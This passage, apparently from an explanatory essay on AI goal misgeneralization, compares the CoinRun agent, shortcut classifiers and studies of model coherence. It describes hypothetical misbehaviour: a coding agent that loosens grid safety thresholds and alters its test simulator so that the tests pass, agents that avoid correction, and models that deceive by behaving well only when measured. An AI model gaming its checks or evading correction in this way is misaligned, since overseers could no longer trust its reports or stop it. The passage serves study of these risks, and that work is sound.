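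Plain descriptions would also make it easier to compare cases that now go by different names. A hospital might use a cancer classifier that relies on rulers in the images for many thousands of patients, and some could die of cancers it missed. The CoinRun agent has a wrong goal in the full sense of the 2022 definitions, but it has never hurt anyone. A funder who set priorities by label would start with the agent, while one who set them by expected harm would start with the hospital. The second funder could still put a future agent with wide access to computers and money ahead of both, because of what that agent could reach and how hard it would be to stop.

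## Can a wrong goal be told apart from a lack of ability?

Researchers who name competent wrong-goal pursuit separately need a test for which failures the name covers. They can't rely on existing labels, because the same X-ray classifier has been described as both goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning. The two 2022 papers on goal misgeneralization each propose a definition. Both definitions are meant to cover the CoinRun agent, which kept running to the right after the coin had been moved, but they differ on whether classifiers that rely on shortcuts count.

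### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues built their definition on earlier work about when it makes sense to say that a system has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people can predict a system either from its mechanism or from the beliefs and desires they attribute to it. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A neural network that plays Go is easier to predict from a goal, because its mechanism is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal, even if the network only reacts to the board and never searches ahead.

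Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it tries to maximise. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions, "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature", are about equally simple.

To turn this into a test, an observer records a trajectory τ, the series of situations a system met and the actions it took. The observer then works out how probable that trajectory would be under each description. For agents, the formula is

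p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R).

Here R stands for a possible reward, η(R) for how plausible the observer found that reward beforehand, and p(τ | R) for the chance that a system pursuing R would produce this trajectory. The sum runs over every reward the observer considers. The formula for devices has the same form, with fixed rules d in place of rewards:

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

If the observer initially considers the two descriptions equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)). Langosco and colleagues say a system shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average over its trajectories there.

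They tried the formula on a 20-by-20 grid, where the reward could be on any accessible square. The table gives their results for four kinds of path. The middle columns are negative logarithms, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, path leads to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the old position (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
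| Start moved, path wanders at random (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, path leads to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula separates the two failures clearly, but Langosco and colleagues scripted these paths to imitate each kind of behaviour, and no trained system produced them. The wandering path moved in a random direction for up to 50 steps. Someone who guessed each of 50 moves, with a one in four chance of being right, would score 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The device description therefore did no better than guessing, and came out ahead only because the agent description did slightly worse. The experiment shows that the formula can tell a direct walk from an aimless one, but not that the failures of trained systems divide so clearly.

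The result also depends on which rewards and rules the observer allows. The devices in the grid could detect only what kind of square they were facing, so none could follow a rule such as "turn left at this square". Orseau and colleagues warn that with one otherwise attractive prior over devices, everything may look like an agent, and they suggest penalizing the agent description to compensate.

Langosco and colleagues concede that in complex environments it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. They report the calculation only for the grid, so their verdict on CoinRun rests on judgement. A sceptic could describe the CoinRun agent by the rule "press right, and jump when something is in the way", which is about as short as the goal "get as far right as possible" and would put the agent close to the thermostat. But the agent copes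 with enemies and obstacles in levels it has never seen, and a rule that covered all of those reactions would be much longer than the goal.

### Quick tuning

Shah and colleagues define the failure without rewards or trajectories. Their test of capability is whether developers could quickly tune the model to the task, by further training on a small amount of data or just with a better prompt. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well with no tuning at all. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things of a model in a new setting:

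1. It is capable of the intended task.
2. Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The capability condition is an addition to Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. Under their definition, an agent that walks purposefully to the wrong place qualifies even if it could never have found the right one.

The CoinRun agent clearly meets the other two conditions and very probably meets the capability condition, since fetching a coin takes the same running and jumping as reaching the end of the level. But when Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position, they trained new agents instead of tuning the one that had learned the wrong goal. Their result shows that such a network can learn the task, but it doesn't show how quickly the misdirected agent could switch to it. Brown and Young provide some indirect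 evidence. When they changed the target object partway through training their maze agents, rewards often dropped and then recovered rapidly, as one would expect if the agents kept their ability to navigate and only had to learn a new destination.

The condition about some other goal, like Hubinger's definitions, would count a stuck agent as succeeding at the goal of staying put. Shah and colleagues therefore chose only examples in which the model does nearly as well as possible on a "non-trivial" task, though the observer has to decide what counts as trivial.

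They also don't say how quick "quickly" is, a question they call thorny. In their flight-booking example, they assume that someone can set the assistant's three weights by hand. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because that only requires changing the weights, but not the itinerary with the fewest daytime flights, because that requires a feature it doesn't have. Nobody can list a large neural network's features this way, so experiments have to determine what it is capable of.

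### Where the definitions put the wolf classifier

Langosco and colleagues' definition applies only to reinforcement learning, so it excludes the wolf classifier. The classifier is also clearly a device, which takes a picture as input and outputs a label. Its label for one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next, so it has no course of events to steer.

This exclusion comes more from the choice of setting than from the formula. We could treat the classifier as an agent that makes a single move and gets a reward for answering "wolf" when there is snow. With comparable priors, the formula would then give a probability of around one half, as for the thermostat, because "it says wolf when it detects snow" and "it tries to say wolf when it detects snow" predict exactly the same labels. The agent description becomes useful only when one goal explains a long series of moves more briefly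 than a list of reactions could. This distinguishes the CoinRun agent from the wolf classifier, regardless of how dangerous either one is.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a classifier's mistake can count as a wrong goal if developers could quickly tune the classifier to the intended task. This test is hard to apply to the wolf classifier, which learned from only 20 photographs, because tuning it could hardly be quicker than training it from scratch. A large network trained on millions of pictures might make the same mistake about snow and pass the test easily. Whether a mistake shows a wrong goal therefore depends on what else the network has learned. This makes sense if the point is to find systems that are capable of more than they do, but it gives no reason to treat classifiers and agents differently.

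A more recent definition requires more ability but does no more to exclude classifiers. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including those about things its developers can't observe. It compares the training objective U with a rival objective Ũ. Training is ambiguous between the two if, in every training situation, the same policies are best for both. Under its definition, a system misgeneralises its goal if it is optimal for U throughout training but, in new situations, is optimal for some Ũ and does very badly by U.

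They prove that training can produce a system that misgeneralises if training is ambiguous between U and a rival goal that diverges substantially from U outside training, and if the training method may return any system that is optimal in training. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. It formalises the point about underspecification that correct feedback can't separate goals it rewards equally.

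The definition requires competence, because a system that breaks down in the new situations can't be optimal there for any ordinary objective. Taken literally, though, it is too strict. An agent that runs right but sometimes dies on the way isn't optimal even for "go right", so hardly any real system would qualify. The definition also doesn't exclude classifiers. One of Friedl and colleagues' examples is a system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. It may learn to predict the label a human engineer would give, which matches the correct label until the code contains an error too subtle for the engineer to notice. Of these definitions, only the one limited to reinforcement learning distinguishes the wolf classifier from the CoinRun agent.

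### One behaviour, many explanations

All three definitions assume that a system's behaviour can be divided into what it pursues and how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine this division. They were studying how a machine might learn what people want by watching them, but the proof applies to any system that acts.

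They describe a system by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy π, a complete account of what the system does in each situation. It contains all the system's skill and all its errors. A planner and a reward together explain the policy if

p(R) = π.

For any policy π and any reward, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π, which proves the claim. The theorem assumes the observer already knows the entire policy, so watching the system for longer wouldn't help.

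The CoinRun agent's behaviour therefore fits at least three accounts. Its goal may be to go right, and it may pursue that goal competently. Its goal may be to get the coin, but its planner makes it run right regardless. Or its goal may be to avoid going right, but its planner always chooses the action that serves that goal worst.

People would dismiss the last account as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't lead to the sensible one. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, so that the system wants the opposite and plans against its own goal, the new explanation is about as simple as the old one. Another explanation, among the simplest of all, is that the system gets a reward for doing whatever it does. They also argue, though less formally, that the explanation a person would find reasonable is more complex than these trivial ones.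 To reach it, an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, such as a view of what counts as approximately rational behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues' test relies on an assumption of this kind, that agents usually choose the best action for their reward and make only random mistakes. This assumption rules out the perverse planner, but the test will give wrong results for a system that makes systematic errors. That could matter for CoinRun, since Langosco and colleagues write that an agent there might not recognise the coin when it is somewhere else. If so, the agent lacks an ability, and the most famous example of a wrong goal would be partly a failure of perception.

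Commenters on *2-D Robustness*, the 2019 note that plotted capability and alignment on separate axes, debated the same difficulty. One reader asked for a capability failure that wasn't also a failure of the objective. Another offered a classifier that gets a picture of a panda wrong, but if its objective is to classify pandas accurately, it has failed at that too. A better example was a robot that chooses its movements by searching for a plan that scores well on a reward function its engineers wrote. In unfamiliar surroundings, the search may be too hard, and the robot may do badly by that function. This robot's goal is written in its program, while a trained network's goal usually has to be inferred.

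The first reader then asked what use a second axis was if nobody could separate goals from abilities. The reply was that Armstrong and Mindermann had only ruled out separating them from behaviour without further assumptions, and that people often have more information. For instance, they can retrain a model slightly or change its prompt and see what happens.

This is a good reply, because the theorem treats the policy as fixed. How fast a network learns something new depends on what is stored inside it, which its present behaviour may not reveal. Two agents could run past the coin in the same way, although one would learn to fetch it after a hundred levels and the other only after a million. Sometimes the ability shows without any tuning. The language model Gopher output a needless question about the value of 6, then gave the right answer to 6 + 2, so it could clearly do the arithmetic.

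Even so, tuning doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Suppose the CoinRun agent can't recognise a coin away from the end of a level, but could learn to in a few minutes. It would count as capable under the tuning test, although it lacked the skill when it failed. Researchers would have to decide whether being able to learn a skill quickly counts as already having it.

### Two proxies in one agent

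The internals of the CoinRun agent complicate the distinction further. The agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

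The runs with the permeable end wall showed that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right, although the reward was for neither. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just to the left of the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, or come back after passing through, but the agent always kept going.

Under a definition based on behaviour, the agent's goal was to go right, since the actor chooses the moves. This answer is useful for predicting the agent's next move. It may be less useful for predicting the effect of more training, in which the critic's estimates would influence what the actor learned. But the experiment also supports attributing goals, because the two candidate goals led to different predictions that the researchers could test.

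### Does attributing a goal predict anything?

Brown and Young's maze agents provide a larger test. The 276 new environments covered every possible pair from 24 coloured shapes, and each agent had 100 runs in each of them. To rank the objects, Brown and Young gave each one a score s for each agent, so that the chance of the agent choosing object A over object B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

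If an agent had no stable preferences, 24 scores could not summarise the results for 276 pairs. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right about 90% of the time, excluding near-ties. This is good evidence that the agents' choices were coherent, especially because the objects included colours and shapes that no agent had been trained to seek.

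They could also predict the preferences from an agent's training history. Their model used 57 parameters for 298 agents, each with 4.8 million parameters. It picked the preferred object in 79% to 88% of pairs, depending on whether they counted runs in which the agent reached neither object. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages far better than chance.

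Attributing a goal predicts behaviour in these mazes. It is less clear whether it predicts behaviour better than a device description would, because Brown and Young compared their model with random guessing and with variants of itself, not with a model of agents that merely react to what they see. Their own model is also rather close to a reactive one, since it gives each colour and shape a weight and adds the weights up, much as a simple classifier might weigh snow against the colour of an animal's fur.

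The agents also resembled image classifiers in what they learned. They usually gave shape more weight than colour, as earlier research had found for classifiers of the same general design. A maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line was an exception, preferring a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. But the general pattern suggests that an agent's choice of destination can depend on the same biases as a classifier's choice of shortcut. Coherent preferences don't distinguish the agents from the classifiers, because both have them, unlike a system that acts at random.

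### What would settle the point

Researchers could collect failures from classifiers, game agents and language models and measure how hard each one is to repair. They would divide the number of examples needed to tune the failed system to the intended task by the number that the same kind of network needs to learn the task from scratch. A low ratio would suggest that the system already had the ability. If the ratios formed two distinct groups, the tuning test would have a natural threshold. If they were spread evenly, any threshold would be arbitrary, and a wrong goal and a lack of ability would differ only in degree.

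Researchers could also fit a goal model and a reaction model to each system's behaviour, with the same number of adjustable parameters, and see which better predicts what the system does when something blocks its usual route. A system that pursues a goal should find another way to reach it, while one that has learned a habit should repeat its old moves. In the maze of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, for example, an agent that seeks red objects should go around a new wall to reach one. The wolf classifier has no route to block. If the goal model predicted behaviour clearly better for many agents but never for classifiers, that would be good grounds for a concept that covers only agents, as Langosco and colleagues propose. If it did better no more often for agents than for classifiers, the broader definition would fit the evidence better, and the wolf classifier would belong in the same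 category as the CoinRun agent.

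## Does a competent system with a wrong goal do more harm than one that breaks down?

Langosco and colleagues wrote that an agent with a wrong goal could reach arbitrarily bad states, citing a mathematical result from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). The result gives conditions under which a system that optimises an incomplete version of what people want will do damage without limit. It supports only part of the claim that competence makes failure more harmful, because that claim also depends on what a system that breaks down would do in the same situation, which the result doesn't cover.

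### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L numbers, called attributes, each of which measures something a person cares about. The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise together. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible. A robot, their word for any AI system, receives an objective that depends on only some of the attributes. It keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as it can go.

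If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value, even if the robot has no hostility towards the person. This happens because, as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it and use the freed resources for attributes the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the scores for these four attributes, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, which start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each (the starting scores are invented). True utility is then 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and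 engagement raises utility at first, to a maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. But the system's objective can still increase, so the system keeps shifting resources until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. Utility is then about 14.1. In the simulation, people eventually ended up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the objective included.

The loss in this example is limited, because scores below zero would use up resources too. For the loss to be unlimited, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. Mathematically, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact for every u, which rules out sets that stretch to infinity. At least one attribute missing from the objective must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the robot will end up at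 or below any chosen level of utility, however low, if that attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for every incomplete objective that rises with the attributes it mentions, and for every method of optimising it.

A smaller invented example shows how much depends on that minimum. Let x be an attribute in the objective and y one that the objective leaves out, with x + y ≤ 4 and

U = 10 − 2^(−x) − 2^(−y).

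Each attribute matters less the more of it there is, while a shortage becomes rapidly worse. The robot raises x at the expense of y:

| x | y | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 8 | −4 | −6.0 |
| 14 | −10 | −1,014 |

How much harm the robot can do depends on the world as well as on the robot. If y can't fall below 0, the robot stops at the third row and the person is no worse off than at the start, but if y can fall to −10, the same robot with the same objective causes a disaster.

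The theorem takes the robot's objective as given, so it applies equally whether a designer wrote down the wrong objective or training produced one despite correct feedback. It is therefore a reason to worry about wrong objectives in general, not about goal misgeneralization in particular.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) received mixed reviews from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published it. One reviewer thought the result followed mostly from the assumptions. In this reviewer's paraphrase, going arbitrarily far must do arbitrarily great harm unless there is some way to go that far without doing so. Another objected that the model assumes an AI that can perform any task, whereas engineers build systems for specific tasks and test them. That objection is weaker now that general-purpose agents are widely used, but the first still stands. The theorem shows how unlimited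 harm could arise, but it does not establish whether the real world meets its conditions.

### Competence compared with chance

An objective can also account for every outcome but value one of them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that agree with human values about almost every state of the world. In its example, an AI controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People value letting both trains go straight on at 0.9, turning one of them at 0.7 or 0.4, depending on which, and turning both at 0, because the trains then crash. The AI's values match in the first three cases, but it values the crash at 1, so it will choose the crash.

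Cross and colleagues prove that this problem is hard to rule out by testing. If people regard no state as perfect, some catastrophic objective will pass any test that tolerates disagreement about even a single state. They don't show that training is likely to produce such an objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes related work in which optimising an imperfect measure can be useless, harmful or catastrophic, depending on how common very large errors in the measure are.

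In the railway example, a broken controller that set the switches at random would crash the trains one time in four, and the average value of its choices would be 0.5. The competent controller is worse, but the broken one isn't safe either. With 20 switches and only one combination that causes a crash, a random controller would choose it about once in a million attempts. As with harms that take many steps, competence adds most to the danger when few of the possible outcomes are disasters.

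A slight error in its objective can make a competent agent do worse than a random one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), an agent has to pass through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step, to reach a large reward. It then returns to a neutral state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it can try again. A person might value the intermediate state because it leads to the reward. If the agent's objective includes a little of that value, its best policy under that objective can be to stay in the intermediate state forever, which gives the lowest possible average score. An agent that moved at random would do better because it would sometimes collect the reward.

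Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, in the real world, competence often makes a system with a wrong goal more harmful. They imagine a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that pursued an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

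Their more practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Random actions would do little harm, because it takes considerable skill to write a change that the maintainers will accept. A very capable agent whose goal was to reduce outages could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code so that the tests still passed. Outages would become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise.

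These examples are plausible, but the theorems don't show that random behaviour is usually safe. Marklund and colleagues assume this, then ask how much information designers must provide to make a competent agent safe too. They also write that most known cases of systems exploiting faulty objectives are benign. They prove that an agent with a modest amount of information about what people want can outperform uninformed behaviour if its capabilities are suitably limited, and the recommender also did some good before it did harm.

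In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), they acknowledge that random actions could be disastrous in some environments. They therefore measure harm against what would have happened with no agent at all, which they call the baseline value V₀. Their other reference point, V₁, is roughly the value of a world without the benefits that people have built up and would go on to create. (The subscripts here are simplified.) Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

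V ≤ ηV₁ + (1 − η)V₀.

A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline, but goes only a tiny part of the way from V₀ to V₁. The usual definitions of goal misgeneralization don't make this distinction. Marklund and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues require the agent to earn "low reward" but never formally define how low. An agent that misses an opportunity and one that causes a disaster can both meet that requirement.

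### What wrong goals cost in experiments

By this measure, the CoinRun agent did no harm. Only the coin earns a reward, so an agent that runs skilfully past it scores 0, the same as an agent that gets stuck at the start or no agent at all. The running agent may do slightly better than the stuck one, since it sometimes hits the coin by accident. The best-known example of a competent wrong goal therefore does not support the claim that such goals do more harm than breakdowns.

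Another agent in Shah and colleagues' experiments also lost only potential gains. It earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present during its short training games. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on long games.

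The agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order is better evidence. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. Shah and colleagues then paired it with an "anti-expert", which always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert skilfully around the obstacles and repeatedly lost points, although it could observe its own rewards. It scored far below the 0 or 1 that doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned.

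This is the most direct comparison in these experiments, because the same agent had also broken down when the researchers turned its view upside down. When it broke down, it got stuck in one place and did little, but when it kept its skills and followed the wrong partner, it did active harm, as measured by its own reward. Another team had built the agent for research on learning from others, so Shah and colleagues had not trained it to fail. But they had programmed the anti-expert to mislead it, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm its habit of following would do with ordinary partners.

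In another of their experiments, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped down in a small grid that could hold ten trees. When n trees were standing, the chance that a new one would appear at the next step was

r = max(r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

This chance was about 22% with five trees left and about 9% with one left. With none left, it dropped to its minimum, r_min, which the researchers set at one in a million. The best strategy was therefore to chop fewer trees when they became scarce.

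At first the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so the forest usually stayed full. As it got better at chopping, it cleared the forest completely in most of the 256 running copies of the game. It then went through a long period with almost no reward before it learned to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers set r_min to zero, the forest never came back.

Shah and colleagues interpret this as the pursuit of a wrong goal, chopping trees as fast as possible. The agent could also be described as not yet knowing how trees regrow, which would make the behavior partly a failure of ability. Either way, the agent did more damage once it was skilled than it had as a beginner. But the rules for regrowth, which were the same at both stages, determined whether the damage was permanent.

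Shah and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the more capable of two older language models gave the more harmful answer. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced only more questions, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT, which was trained to follow instructions, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It is unclear whether this counts as goal misgeneralization, because the people who rated InstructGPT's answers in training were told to put helpfulness first.

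### Worse than chance with almost no skill

Competence need not amount to much for a system to choose the worst option available. Shah and colleagues' flight-booking assistant, for example, had learned the weights 1, −5 and 2 for cost, stops and night flights, while Alice's own were −1, −5 and −3. Suppose it now has to choose between two nonstop flights:

| Flight | Score by Alice's weights | Score by the learned weights |
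|---|---|---|
| By day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| By night, cost 9 | −9 − 3 = −12 | 9 + 2 = 11 |

The assistant books the expensive night flight, which is the worst choice for Alice. An assistant that picked at random would book it only half the time, and its average score by her weights would be −8 instead of −12. The gap could widen with more flights, because a random choice would rarely be the worst one.

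The flight assistant has no plan and no way to get around an obstacle. It does worse than chance only because it is consistent and its weights are wrong. The wolf classifier could also do worse than chance. On photographs that showed only huskies on snow and wolves on grass, it would get nearly every answer wrong, while a coin toss would get about half right. Doing worse than chance therefore doesn't distinguish capable agents from classifiers that rely on shortcuts. A capable agent differs in having worse options to choose from. The flight assistant can waste Alice's money and her night's sleep, but it can only choose from the list of flights.

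### Breakdowns that kill

Some systems work in places where a mistake is dangerous whatever its cause. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The Board also blamed the human operator, who was looking at a phone, and Uber's poor safety practices.

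The software failed to make sense of an unusual situation rather than skilfully pursuing a goal. It could cause a death without a long plan because the car was already moving at speed. The case isn't a pure example of shortcut learning, since engineers had built in part of the faulty assumption. But it shows that an incompetent system can kill when it controls something dangerous. In traffic, unlike in the coding agent's electricity company, random actions would be among the most harmful.

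Injuries from medical shortcuts are harder to document. Shah and colleagues' list of misled medical classifiers mentions no patient who came to harm. That is weak evidence of safety, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for years, and even then people may not connect it with the software. Small error rates also add up. If a classifier contributed to one serious missed diagnosis in every 10,000 scans, 10 million scans would lead to 1,000 such cases.

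### Harm per act, number of acts and time until correction

A rough way to compare such different failures is to multiply three quantities:

total harm = average harm per act × acts per day × days until correction.

The figures below are invented, and a "point" is an arbitrary unit of harm.

| System | Harm per act | Acts per day | Days until correction | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan classifier that relies on a shortcut | 1 | 20,000 | 300 | 6,000,000 |
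| Agent that acts erratically | 10 | 50 | 1 | 500 |
| Agent with a wrong goal that operators can stop | 100 | 50 | 2 | 10,000 |
| The same agent if it avoids correction | 100 | 50 | 2,000 | 10,000,000 |

In these figures, each act of the agent with a wrong goal does 100 times as much harm as an average use of the classifier. The classifier still does far more harm in total if operators can stop that agent within two days. The agent does more only when it avoids correction. The erratic agent does the least harm, mainly because its failure is obvious, whereas the classifier's mistakes look like ordinary results.

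Correction also matters in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. If a person can inspect the world at regular intervals and change the robot's objective or switch it off, unlimited loss is no longer guaranteed. But if the robot could do any amount of damage between inspections, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee a benefit only if the robot wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't hinder changes to its objective. The person must also include in that objective the attributes that matter most at the time. As one NeurIPS reviewer objected, choosing those attributes requires knowing the true utility function, and someone who knew it could simply give it to the robot.

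The multiplication treats harm as accumulating steadily until someone intervenes, but in the version of the tree game without regrowth, stopping the agent after it had felled the last tree would have saved no trees. One irreversible act by a very capable system could outweigh everything else in the table. The case for giving wrong goals special attention depends heavily on such acts, because a shortcut can just as well cause frequent small harms.

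A competent system with a wrong goal can therefore do more harm than one that breaks down when severe harm takes skill to cause, because a broken system would almost never cause such harm by accident. But the competent system doesn't always do more harm in practice. A breakdown on a busy road or a shortcut in a widely used medical test can kill more people than a wrong goal in a system that can do little or that people can quickly stop.

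## Do current models pursue wrong goals coherently and resist correction?

Game agents can't show whether a capable system with a wrong goal would pursue it consistently and keep people from stopping it. Language models that write software and operate computers for hours on their own are better test subjects. By late 2026, both experiments and real accidents had produced evidence about them.

### Consistent and scattered errors

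People who fear a superintelligent AI with the wrong goal usually assume that it would be "supercoherent", as the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) put it. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures, yet they undermine their own plans and change their objectives over time. In a survey, Sohl-Dickstein had one group of people rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, while another group ranked them by coherence. The entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent with the second, though these rankings reflect only people's impressions.

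Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure coherence directly. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein and other researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no common direction. In the following invented example, the right answer is 10.

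| Four answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 13, 7, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 11, 15, 11, 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0.31 |

The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but only the first errs in a consistent direction.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

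Harder questions tend to get longer responses, so difficulty alone might have explained the pattern. To test this, the team split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer responses were much more incoherent but about equally accurate. When asked one question about its own disconnection repeatedly, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, which is hard to reconcile with a settled goal of staying switched on.

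The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This is the reverse of goal misgeneralization, but the networks had the same single objective in training and testing, so they could not have confused two goals as the CoinRun agent did.

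The same limitation applies to the benchmarks. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined right answers because they needed such answers to measure bias. They didn't test the models under a distribution shift that would separate a proxy goal from the intended one, so we can learn little from their results about how often such a shift produces consistent errors.

Hägele and colleagues distinguish two sources of bias. One is the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, which would include goal misgeneralization. The other, misspecification, is the gap between what training rewarded and what the designers wanted. They believe their own tasks involved little misspecification, but worry that it would dominate in badly specified settings as models become more capable and their other errors shrink towards zero. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial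 accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, and that faulty rewards deserve relatively more attention.

### Disputes over "coherence"

The essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion depends on an unusual meaning of "incoherent". By that definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, although it hardly ever errs, and a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as highly coherent. The essay also disputes the emphasis on larger models. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions.

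It also objects that the smallest networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. The same problem arises with any pass-or-fail software test. Suppose a model passes with probability p, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A model that never passes scores 0, or perfectly coherent, whether it can't write the code or deliberately doesn't. Splitting error into bias and variance therefore can't distinguish a wrong goal from a missing skill. The wolf classifier, which is reliably wrong about huskies on snow, would look as coherent as the CoinRun agent.

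In a reply, Sohl-Dickstein maintained that a model with low bias would be much better to face, because any unwanted goal it pursued would vary from one run to the next. He argued that developers work hard to reduce total error but not to change its composition, so it is still worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. He also denied that the framework leaves out deceptive models, since a deceiver would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted, which would count as bias. This is right about a deceiver that has begun to act, but one that behaved well whenever anyone was measuring it would produce no errors to divide into bias and variance.

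The team conceded part of the criticism and revised its summary of the work. One member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and noted that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single run are consistent with one another. A model might therefore still form a harmful plan in only one run out of five but carry it out with great persistence in that run, which is the possibility that matters most for the argument from stakes.

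### Narrow training with broad effects

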